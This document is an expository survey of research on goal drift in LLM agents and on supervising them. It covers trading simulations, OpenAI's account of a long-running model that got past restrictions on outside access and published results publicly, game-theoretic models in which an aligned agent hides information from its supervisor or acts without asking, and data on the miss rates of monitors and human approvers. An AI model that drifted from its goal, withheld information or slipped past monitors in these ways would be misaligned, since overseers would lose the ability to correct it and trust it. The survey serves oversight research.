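An agent may gradually depart from its assigned goal during a task, even if no single step looks wrong. This is called goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In the paper's example, a search agent has already found the actress it needs to answer a question, but runs three more searches on the same film.

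### Scoring what an agent does and fails to do

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift with a simulated trading job in which two goals conflict. The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional investment fund. Each step represents one quarter, when the agent receives a budget, news and growth forecasts for the available stocks. It can then look up companies' emissions and buy or sell stocks. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. The fast-growing stocks all belong to heavy emitters, so every purchase favours one goal at the expense of the other.

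Arike and colleagues compare each test run with a baseline run in which nothing pulls the same model away from its goal. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal. Then

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. Buying unsuitable stocks raises the score. Leaving money idle also raises it, because the agent receives repeated reminders to invest.

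An agent can also drift by failing to sell stocks that no longer fit its goal. Let ψ be the share of the final portfolio that conflicts with the goal:

drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)

An agent that ends with 30% of its portfolio in heavy emitters, compared with 5% in the baseline, would score 0.25. Both measures range from 0 to 1, with negative results counted as zero. The scores measure change, so an agent that pursued its goal badly from the start would show little drift.

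The two scores correspond to the drift *d* and the accumulated deviation *e* in the repository example. New purchases are like new deletions, and unsold holdings are like files already missing.

### Drift in the trading simulation

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. In one experiment, Arike and colleagues put them under pressure for 30 quarters. Investors sent unhappy emails, news reports described rivals doing well with the opposite strategy, and colleagues asked unrelated technical questions. Once an agent began to drift, news reports praised its new direction. No message told the agent to change its goal.

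All four models drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. Their scores for drift through action were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. They drifted very little when the prompt included a few more sentences identifying this as their only goal and instructing them to ignore the other one. This change is easy to make, but few real tasks have a single goal that justifies ignoring everything else.

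The harder experiment required the agent to change course by itself. The agent's final goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion. It had to check the fund's size, notice when the fund passed that threshold, then sell its shares in heavy emitters and buy low-emission stocks from then on. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, or about 2,900 to 90,800 tokens on average, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed.

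All the models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, about 15,000 tokens, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of its 240 runs, but in the most difficult conditions it occasionally drifted slightly by not selling unsuitable stocks. Inaction was generally the bigger problem. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no unsuitable stocks without pressure, but it kept more of the ones it already had after longer profit phases, which a supervisor who checked only new purchases would have missed.

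Arike and colleagues also asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, and the answers largely matched the scores. In one run, GPT-4o stated its goal correctly and then noted that it still had heavy emitters to sell. So asking an agent to restate its goal may be a useful check, at least when the agent has no reason to hide anything.

The results come from one simulation with two opposed goals and unusually persistent pressure. For each model, the 20 test runs at a given length continued from the same profit phase, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a different history. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare future models because the best model already showed almost no drift.

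### Why earlier actions matter

Goal drift seems to depend more on the agent's record of its own earlier actions than on the length of the transcript or the complexity of the portfolio. To test whether agents drift because a longer transcript puts their next decision further from the original instruction, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure. In another test, they cleared the agent's context but left its portfolio and system prompt unchanged. Drift then no longer increased significantly with the length of the profit phase.

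Their preferred explanation is pattern-matching, a model's tendency to continue the kind of behaviour it finds in its context. After 64 quarters of buying for profit, buying for profit again is the obvious continuation. They tested this by replacing the agent's earlier responses and tool calls with random strings, while keeping the messages it had received. Drift scores rose with the number of these strings in the context.

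Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Each correlation between these scores and the original ones uses five data points, and most are not statistically significant. The scores can also mislead, because an agent that imitates random strings can't call its tools and so gets the maximum score without having adopted any other goal. The test supports the idea that agents imitate their context, but it doesn't establish that imitation explains the return to profit-seeking.

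*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes agents that ran a simulated vending-machine business, in some cases for more than 20 million tokens. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a run is safe to leave unwatched until it reaches a certain length.

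### Drift that passes from one agent to another

If agents imitate their context, they might also imitate another agent's mistakes. Arike and colleagues found signs of this when they swapped transcripts between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to drift through action after continuing a profit phase written by GPT-4o mini, which had never happened with its own. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, examined the effect in newer models, using the same trading simulation but a different score:

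drift at step t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) ÷ total budget

A portfolio with 70% in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. This score describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero. These scores are therefore not comparable with those of Arike and colleagues.

Menon and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. During 30 steps of direct pressure, all of them showed zero or near-zero drift, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model continue for ten steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The original system prompt was still in place.

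| What GPT-4o-mini had done before the handover | Models that consistently returned to the goal |
|---|---|
| Drifted during 30 steps under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Drifted after a 16-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Drifted after a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |

Most of the other models could still identify the right goal. After the 32-step phase, they typically invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks that GPT-4o-mini had left them.

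It is hard to predict which models will inherit drift. Qwen3-235B was fairly good at following its system prompt when a user message directly contradicted it, but it readily adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt spelled out that the budget included money already invested, so some apparent drift may be a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

The effect was also weaker in a second simulation, where the agent managed an emergency-room queue. It had instructions to put insured patients first but faced pressure to go by medical need. When models took over from a drifting agent, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably in the pressure test. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choices may have helped, or that the models' own values played a part. They ran each trading experiment ten times and each hospital experiment five times, so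 small differences between models mean little.

Values clearly matter in some tasks. GPT-5-mini resisted direct pressure in the trading simulation, but Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, got it to abandon an instruction completely. They told it to write fast code that skipped a repeated security check, but put comments in the code in favour of keeping the check. Its violation rate rose from about zero to 100% by the ninth of 12 coding tasks. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. Some supervisors might welcome the extra security, but anyone who checked only the first task or two would have wrongly concluded that the agent was following the instruction.

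These findings matter whenever one agent takes over from another, for example when a cheaper model starts a job and a stronger one finishes it. Handing over the full transcript passes on the first agent's habits along with the facts. If the transcript of the repository task shows twenty deletions and no searches, the new agent may keep deleting without searching, even if it would have searched first in a fresh session.

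A fresh context with only the goal and the current state avoids this, and the test in which Arike and colleagues cleared the context suggests that it would help. But it also discards information, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that compressing an agent's context can silently erase constraints. A sensible handover note would probably include the original instructions word for word, the current state of the files, and a request to check for and correct earlier mistakes. The handover experiments passed on whole transcripts, so they don't show how well such a note would work.

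### Why approving each step is not enough

Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to find a weekly meeting time that all six members of a team can attend. The agent proposes 2 p.m. A colleague asks to start half an hour later, and the supervisor approves the change. Over the next few weeks, four others each ask to start another half hour later, and the supervisor approves those changes too. The meeting now starts at 4.30 p.m., so the sixth member, who leaves work at 4, can no longer attend.

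Each step was reasonable on its own. Each request was to move the meeting by half an hour, and the supervisor was never asked whether all six people could still come. The supervisor mistakenly compared each proposal with the previous time rather than with the original goal. If the approval screen had shown everyone's working hours, the supervisor could have spotted the problem at the fourth change, when the start moved to 4 p.m.

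When reviewing the trajectory, a supervisor checks where the whole sequence of actions is heading. This can reveal slow departures like this one, but it takes more reading, and the pattern may not be visible until the agent has already taken several steps. That delay is acceptable if the agent has moved a meeting, which it can move back, but not if it has deleted data that had no backup. An agent that can take irreversible actions therefore needs both trajectory review and approval of single actions, and the approvals are useful only if the supervisor reads each request carefully.

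### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how this problem arose in practice. The company had given some employees limited access to a general-purpose model designed to work on a task for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, the user told it to post results only to Slack, but it got past restrictions on outside access and published them on a public site, as specified in the benchmark's instructions. In another case, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

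OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access and used the incidents to build new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. OpenAI reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer, but gives no figures.

OpenAI's new monitor checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

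OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. However, OpenAI ran and judged the test itself and published neither the number of tasks nor the monitor's error rates, so outsiders can't calculate the monitor's g-mean². OpenAI also acknowledges that the model might not repeat an unwanted action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfectly reconstructed environments. A test on past failures provides little evidence about new kinds of failure.

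The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on a machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another missed action, the model tried without good reason to access colleagues' computing resources, but failed.

After the test, OpenAI restored limited internal access. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed, although it would rely largely on the same monitoring to detect any. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

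### Does correction during a task work?

The simplest correction is a new message from the user. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this on 165 web tasks with six models. They rewrote each task so that the first request was incomplete, contained a mistake or included unnecessary details. A second message corrected the request partway through the task, usually after 60% of the number of steps the agent had taken when given only the first request.

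When a message added a missing requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% without it. It was the best of the six models, and the weakest completed just over 20%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't. The comparison runs never included the full request, so some of the failures may be tasks that were too hard for the model.

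In a typical failure, a user asked about travel times to a university, then added a starting point after the agent had already entered another one. The agent treated the message as new information but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer was for the wrong route. A supervisor who sends a correction should therefore check what the agent changes, because an acknowledgement is weak evidence that the correction worked.

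Changing the system prompt can be even less effective. When Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal after 15 steps, without announcing the change in a new message, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently carried on as before. Sonnet usually switched to the new goal when it used extended reasoning, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

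A supervisor has to understand what an agent is doing before correcting it. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that displays an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and use of time in separate views. The user can interrupt the agent with a message, edit its task or switch to another model. Eight people used the interface to answer questions about one agent's work and an existing dashboard to answer questions about another's.

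| | Existing dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Both differences were statistically significant, though one participant's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the gap in accuracy. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI. But they were looking up facts in finished transcripts, with guidance on where to find them, and none had to notice a problem or correct an agent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and rather homogeneous, and that experiments with live human steering are still to come.

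The second experiment tested automated correction. Small Qwen3.5 agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient record. A larger model, the "manager", audited any incomplete work and told the agent what was missing. Each size of agent had 50 runs.

| Agent size (parameters) | Completion before the audit | Completion after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
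| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The audits used less than 1% of the tokens. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were correct, and Zhao and colleagues list this focus on quantity as a limitation. Many of the 4-billion-parameter model's failures probably came from using the wrong kind of file path, which is a technical error rather than goal drift. No comparison group got a second attempt without the manager's comments, so it is unclear how much those comments contributed.

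Shen and colleagues tested automated steering on search tasks, where each question has a correct answer. Their steering agent, a second language model, reads the goal and the available record after each update. It first quickly estimates how much an intervention could change the outcome. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons longer and writes guidance for the working agent. Like the supervisor, the steering agent faces a POMDP that includes the working agent.

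Shen and colleagues trained the steering agent by returning to intermediate points in earlier runs, trying several interventions at each one, and comparing the final results with those of runs left alone. The trained agent improved average performance across seven sets of questions by 6.66 points, compared with 1.84 points without this training, and intervened an average of 0.93 times per task. In a system of five cooperating agents, trained steering improved the results by 5.34 points, while untrained steering made them worse.

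These results show gains in task performance but don't directly measure drift, and some of the improvement may come from the steering agent's help with the questions themselves. The training also requires a score for the final result, which is easy to provide for a factual question but much harder for a request to clean up a repository, where the worst mistake may not be discovered until days later.

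## When would an agent that shares the supervisor's aims still not defer?

A supervisor can correct an agent most easily if the agent defers, meaning that it stops before an important step and waits for the supervisor's decision. An agent that has drifted from its goal may have no reason to defer, but work in game theory shows that even an agent with exactly the supervisor's aims may act without asking, or hide information, because the two know different things.

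### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 as a simple model of whether an agent would let a person switch it off. The agent is considering a single action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait, in which case the supervisor either allows the action or switches the agent off. Both receive the same payoff, which is u if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The supervisor knows u, while the agent knows only how likely its possible values are. The agent's options are then worth:

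act at once = E[u]

switch off = 0

wait = E[max(u, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because a rational supervisor allows the action exactly when its value u is positive. Suppose the repository agent is 95% sure that the export script is unused. Deleting an unused script is worth 1, and deleting one that a scheduled job needs is worth −10. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. Waiting is worth 0.95, because the supervisor knows whether a scheduled job needs the script and would prevent a harmful deletion. If the agent were certain that the script was unused, both options would be worth 1, so waiting would still lose nothing.

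The result depends on several conditions that later authors have relaxed. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the result requires that asking the supervisor not reduce the payoff. In the repository example, acting at once becomes the better choice if asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.5, or if the supervisor gives the wrong answer more than about 34% of the time.

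### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Garber and colleagues keep the agent's three options but no longer assume that the supervisor knows everything the agent knows. The game starts in a randomly chosen state of the world. The agent and the supervisor each receive a private observation, whose probabilities depend on that state. The agent then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the supervisor decides. The shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead.

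A policy specifies what a player does for each observation. An optimal policy pair is one policy for the agent and one for the supervisor that together give the highest expected payoff of any pair. Both players know the rules and the probabilities.

In the paper's File Deletion Game, an agent has to delete some files on the supervisor's computer. The supervisor knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The agent knows whether the code it has obtained for the job is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

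| Supervisor sees | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the supervisor must decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, approval is worth (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2, so they approve. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

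Now suppose the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code contributes (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. With modern code, the supervisor refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which contributes 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The total is 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

The entire gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which a supervisor who couldn't see the code would have refused. The agent now waits only when the code is modern, so the supervisor can infer this from being asked and make a fully informed decision.

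Garber and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if one player's observation adds nothing to what the other knows. If the agent has nothing to add, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits, as in the original off-switch game, and if the supervisor has nothing to add, there is one in which the agent never waits. The result doesn't require either player to know the full state of the world.

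It seems to follow that a better-informed supervisor should receive more requests, but this is false. In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions of the operating system, and the agent sees whether its code is of type A or type B:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the supervisor can see only the first digit of the version number, they refuse on both 1.x versions and approve on 2.0. The agent's best policy is then to wait every time, for a payoff of (3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 1. A supervisor who can see the full version number can also approve on 1.1, which raises the payoff from always waiting to 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17. But the payoff is higher still if the agent runs type A at once and waits only with type B, so the better-informed supervisor receives half as many requests. Type A then contributes 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, and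 type B, which the supervisor approves on 1.1 and 2.0, contributes 6, for a payoff of 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.33.

Restricting what the agent knows can also make it defer less. In another example, an agent fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the agent can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases. New information can allow the action in a better set of states, which may require the agent to defer more often or less often.

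### Why more communication can mean less deference

The agent can remedy this by telling the supervisor what it knows. Garber and colleagues model this by letting the players exchange messages without penalty before the agent chooses. In the File Deletion Game, if the agent says "legacy" or "modern" and then always waits, the supervisor approves exactly the two profitable combinations, for a payoff of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. This beats the 1.75 that the agent could achieve by acting alone on legacy code. More generally, if the agent can report everything it observes, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits.

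Additional messages never lower the best shared payoff, because the agent and supervisor can ignore them. However, they can make the agent defer less if it can report only part of what it knows. The example in the paper's proof doesn't quite show this, because with the printed numbers, always waiting earns as much after the extra message as waiting less often. Raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie. The following table gives the corrected example, rescaled to whole numbers. The agent sees which of three programs it has, the supervisor sees which of four situations they are in, and all 12 combinations are equally likely.

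| Supervisor sees | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Situation 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| Situation 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| Situation 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

Without messages, if the agent always asks, the supervisor approves only in situation 4. Waiting with program Z then adds 20 to the total, while running it at once would add −2 − 2 + 3 + 20 = 19. The agent therefore waits with all three programs.

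With two possible messages, the agent can tell the supervisor whether it has X or Y, which is the most valuable thing to report because confusing them loses 20. If the agent also waits with Z, Z must share a message with one of the others, say Y. The supervisor approves that message in situations 2 and 4, so Z contributes only −2 + 20 = 18. Running Z at once still contributes 19, so the agent does that instead. With three messages, Z gets its own, the supervisor approves it in situations 3 and 4, and the agent goes back to always waiting.

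| Messages available | Best policy for the agent | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait with X, Y and Z | 5.00 |
| Two | Wait with X and Y, run Z at once | 6.58 |
| Three | Wait with X, Y and Z | 6.92 |

The margins here are small, and the numbers were chosen only to show that the effect is possible. But if X and Y are very rare, one extra message takes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting. An approval screen that shows a command and a short category is a limited channel of this kind, so adding a little more detail doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask more often. Garber and colleagues also give an example in which the agent waits less because the supervisor can tell it less.

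### Hiding information from the supervisor

An agent can also influence the supervisor's decision by changing what the supervisor sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a more general, multi-step model, which is in effect a POMDP with two decision-makers. The agent and the supervisor both act, receive their own observations and share the same reward, but only the supervisor knows the preferences that determine the reward.

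An action interferes with observations if the agent could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the supervisor a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, for example by deleting parts or adding noise.

In one example, the supervisor requests a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Some versions are incompatible with other software on the machine. The agent knows which ones, but it can only remove entries from the list, not send a message. The supervisor then picks a version, and the supervisor and agent each receive a reward of 1 if it works. The agent's optimal policy is to remove the incompatible versions. If four versions are available and only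 one is compatible, removing the other three raises the chance of success from 25% to 100%.

The supervisor can no longer tell which versions are available, but a supervisor who knows the agent's policy has learned which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference at the policy level, although in some games every optimal pair includes individual actions that interfere. They avoid the word "deception" because a supervisor who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. A supervisor who doesn't know the policy may well be misled, for example into thinking that a version has been withdrawn.

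The agent may also interfere with what the supervisor sees to find out what the supervisor wants. In another example, the supervisor has to choose between two computers for a job. The supervisor strongly prefers either computers built for graphics chips or ones built for ordinary processors, but the agent doesn't know which. Both available computers are built for ordinary processors, so the agent makes one look like the graphics type, observes which one the supervisor picks, and uses that choice to assign later jobs. This could spare the supervisor many questions, but most people would probably object to it.

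A supervisor's own mistakes provide yet another reason. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value), so people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Suppose a command has two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary tells the supervisor which setting is better, and the full manual also says by how much. With β = 1, the expected payoffs are:

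summary = 4 × e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

full manual = ½ × [1 × e ÷ (e + 1) + 7 × e⁷ ÷ (e⁷ + 1)] ≈ 3.86

The agent should therefore show only the summary. The manual does worse because it sometimes reveals that the settings differ by only 1, and the supervisor then picks the worse setting 27% of the time. The paper attributes the result partly to the manual's complexity, but the calculation does not take length into account.

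| Reason for interfering | What removes it |
|---|---|
| The agent knows something it can't say | The agent has no private information, or can send all of it to the supervisor |
| The agent needs to learn the supervisor's preferences | Both can tell each other everything they know, or the supervisor's choices reveal their preferences by an agreed code |
| The supervisor makes mistakes | The supervisor chooses without error, provided neither of the other reasons applies |

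These conditions guarantee that at least one optimal pair has no interference, but others may. Communication in the model also takes no time or effort and is perfectly understood. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that real messages take both and that people may misread them, so they expect interference to matter even when an agent can send text.

Shared aims can also make an agent more open. In another of their examples, an agent installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation has a 50% chance of success. Running an experiment afterwards has a payoff of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the supervisor should skip it. If the agent switches logging on, the supervisor runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.5. The optimal agent therefore switches logging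 on, even though the log will show the supervisor when an installation has failed.

### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* treats deference as something an agent can learn. At each step, a fixed, already trained model proposes an action, and the agent and the supervisor choose simultaneously.

| | Supervisor trusts | Supervisor oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays (acts without asking) | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
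| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The supervisor can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The supervisor can't overrule an agent that plays rather than asks, even while watching. The paper adopts this rule to isolate the agent's own incentive to ask. A real harness can hold back an action whether or not the agent asks, so the paper's model leaves out one of the supervisor's main forms of control.

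The central guarantee is that if the agent benefits from switching from asking to playing in some state, the switch can't harm the supervisor. It holds for Markov potential games, in which each player's expected total reward splits into a common part Φ and a private part that depends only on the other player's policy:

agent's value = Φ + U_A(supervisor's policy)

supervisor's value = Φ + U_S(agent's policy)

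When the agent switches from asking to playing, the supervisor's policy stays the same, so U_A doesn't change. Any gain for the agent must then come from Φ, which the supervisor shares. The supervisor could still be worse off if their private part, U_S, fell by more than Φ rose. The paper rules this out with the ask-burden assumption, that U_S never decreases when the agent asks less often. For example, if Φ rises by 2 and U_S rises by 1 because the supervisor spends less attention on questions, they gain 3. If U_S instead falls by 5 because the questions had been keeping them informed, they lose 3 and the guarantee fails.

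This assumption is doubtful under partial observability, because a supervisor often finds out what an agent is doing through the agent's questions. The assumption holds automatically if both players have the same reward, since both private parts are then zero. But the guarantee then amounts to little more than the fact that whatever raises a shared reward is good for both. The paper also gives a version without shared rewards, in which the supervisor can correct the agent only by shutting it down. This version requires the supervisor to value the proposed action at least as highly as the agent does, so it doesn't cover an agent that overrates its own plans.

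A weaker guarantee covers players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward at each step is within κ of a common reward, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the supervisor's total discounted reward by at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40. In the paper's gridworld, a simple test environment, the penalty for entering lava is 50. Small differences at each step can therefore permit a loss almost as large as the penalty for the accident the supervisor wanted to prevent.

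The experiment on ToolEmu scenarios used 144 problems, 114 for training and 30 for testing. Claude Opus 4.5 created each problem by converting a written scenario into a chain of about ten states, with two points on average where a mistake could do harm. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, trained separately for their roles, played the agent and the human supervisor.

In one problem, a user asks the agent to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. The agent has to establish who the guests are and when their access should end. Never asking earns −32 on average and always asking about −18. With the costs the paper states, asking only at the two risky points earns between 10.5 and 12.6. (The paper gives about 21, apparently because it counts only half of the interaction costs.)

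Average reward on the test problems rose from about −20 to 8.4 during training. Training only partly explains why the agent asked at risky points. It already asked at about 85% of them at the start, and its prompt told it to ask when a task was ambiguous or an action could be risky. The larger change was that both players stopped intervening in safe states. Both players could see the full state, so the test left out the differences in knowledge that cause trouble in the other two models. The test was also designed so that oversight always prevented the violation, whereas real reviewers miss many problems.

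### How much depends on the assumptions?

All three models give the agent the same payoff as the supervisor, at least in their main results, but a real supervisor can't be sure that an agent shares their aims. Suppose an agent in the File Deletion Game earned 1 whenever its code ran. It would run all its code without asking, and the supervisor's average payoff would be (3 − 5 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 0.5. With legacy code, however, it would behave the same way as the optimal agent. A supervisor who sees an agent act without asking therefore can't tell from that alone whether its aims are good or bad.

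The supervisor could have the harness enforce waiting, which earns 1 whether or not the agent shares the supervisor's aims. Letting the agent choose earns 1.75 if it shares them and 0.5 if it doesn't. Enforced waiting is therefore better if the chance that the agent's aims differ is above 60%. If the loss from a crash were 50 instead of 5, that threshold would fall to 6%. So it can be reasonable to prevent the agent from acting alone even when doing so would be optimal for an agent with the right aims.

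The shared payoff may also omit something the supervisor cares about, such as being able to explain every deletion to a client. Garber and colleagues note that when a payoff function doesn't capture all of a person's preferences, a policy that maximises it may be undesirable.

The agent and supervisor must also coordinate on the same optimal pair of policies. In one of the paper's games, each player sees a separate number that is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and acting gives a payoff of 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. Two pairs of policies are optimal, each with an average payoff of 0.75, and they swap the roles of 1 and 2. If the agent follows one pair and the supervisor follows the other, the average payoff falls to 0. It would be 0.5 if the agent always waited and the supervisor always approved. An agent that acts alone because it expects the supervisor to understand its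 signals can therefore do worse than one that always waits.

Finding an optimal pair is also computationally hard in general, so real agents and supervisors may never reach one. Garber and colleagues partly address this by modelling a supervisor who infers nothing from being asked and decides only from their own observation. Giving this supervisor more information can still make the agent defer less. It can even lower the shared payoff, from 1/2 to 1/3 in one example, so the agent might have reason to keep such a supervisor less informed.

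The best defence of these assumptions is that they separate the effect of information from the effect of bad aims. If the agent also had its own goals, we couldn't tell whether those goals or its information made it resist oversight. In the File Deletion Game, the agent wants exactly what the supervisor wants, the supervisor makes no mistakes and asking carries no penalty, so only the difference in knowledge can explain why the agent doesn't always wait. Their aims already match, so the solution is to share information, and a one-word message about the code is enough. The examples prove that such situations are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice.

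## What do human supervisors notice, and when do they step in?

Supervisors approve almost every request, and in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 they also approved most of the dangerous ones. The experiment used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until then asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. These findings conflict with the off-switch game's assumption that supervisors answer questions well.

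### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the dangerous commands through its classifier, an automated check that decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

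| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. The classifier caught 800 that the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 that the classifier missed. Together they caught 943, or 89.6%, so human review added only 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate. Anthropic gives the two totals and the 800 and 6, and the other numbers follow by subtraction.

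Reviewers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, so a supervisor can't count on human review to catch what an automated review misses.

A catch rate of 89% is also less reassuring over a long task. If an agent attempts five dangerous actions and the classifier's errors are independent, it catches all five with probability 0.89⁵, or about 56%. At least one gets through the other 44% of the time, and adding a human reviewer like these testers lowers that only to 42%. Real errors are probably not independent, because an agent that has misread its instructions tends to attempt similar actions, and a classifier that catches one of them is likely to catch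 the rest. This makes it less likely that at least one action gets through, but more likely that all five do.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker or less careful from the start.

In the off-switch game from the previous section, deleting the export script at once was worth 0.45, and asking a perfect supervisor was worth 0.95. If the supervisor approves every harmless deletion but stops only 13.6% of the harmful ones, which was the testers' overall rate, asking is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.864 × 10, or about 0.52. If interrupting the supervisor reduces that value by more than 0.07, the agent does better not to ask.

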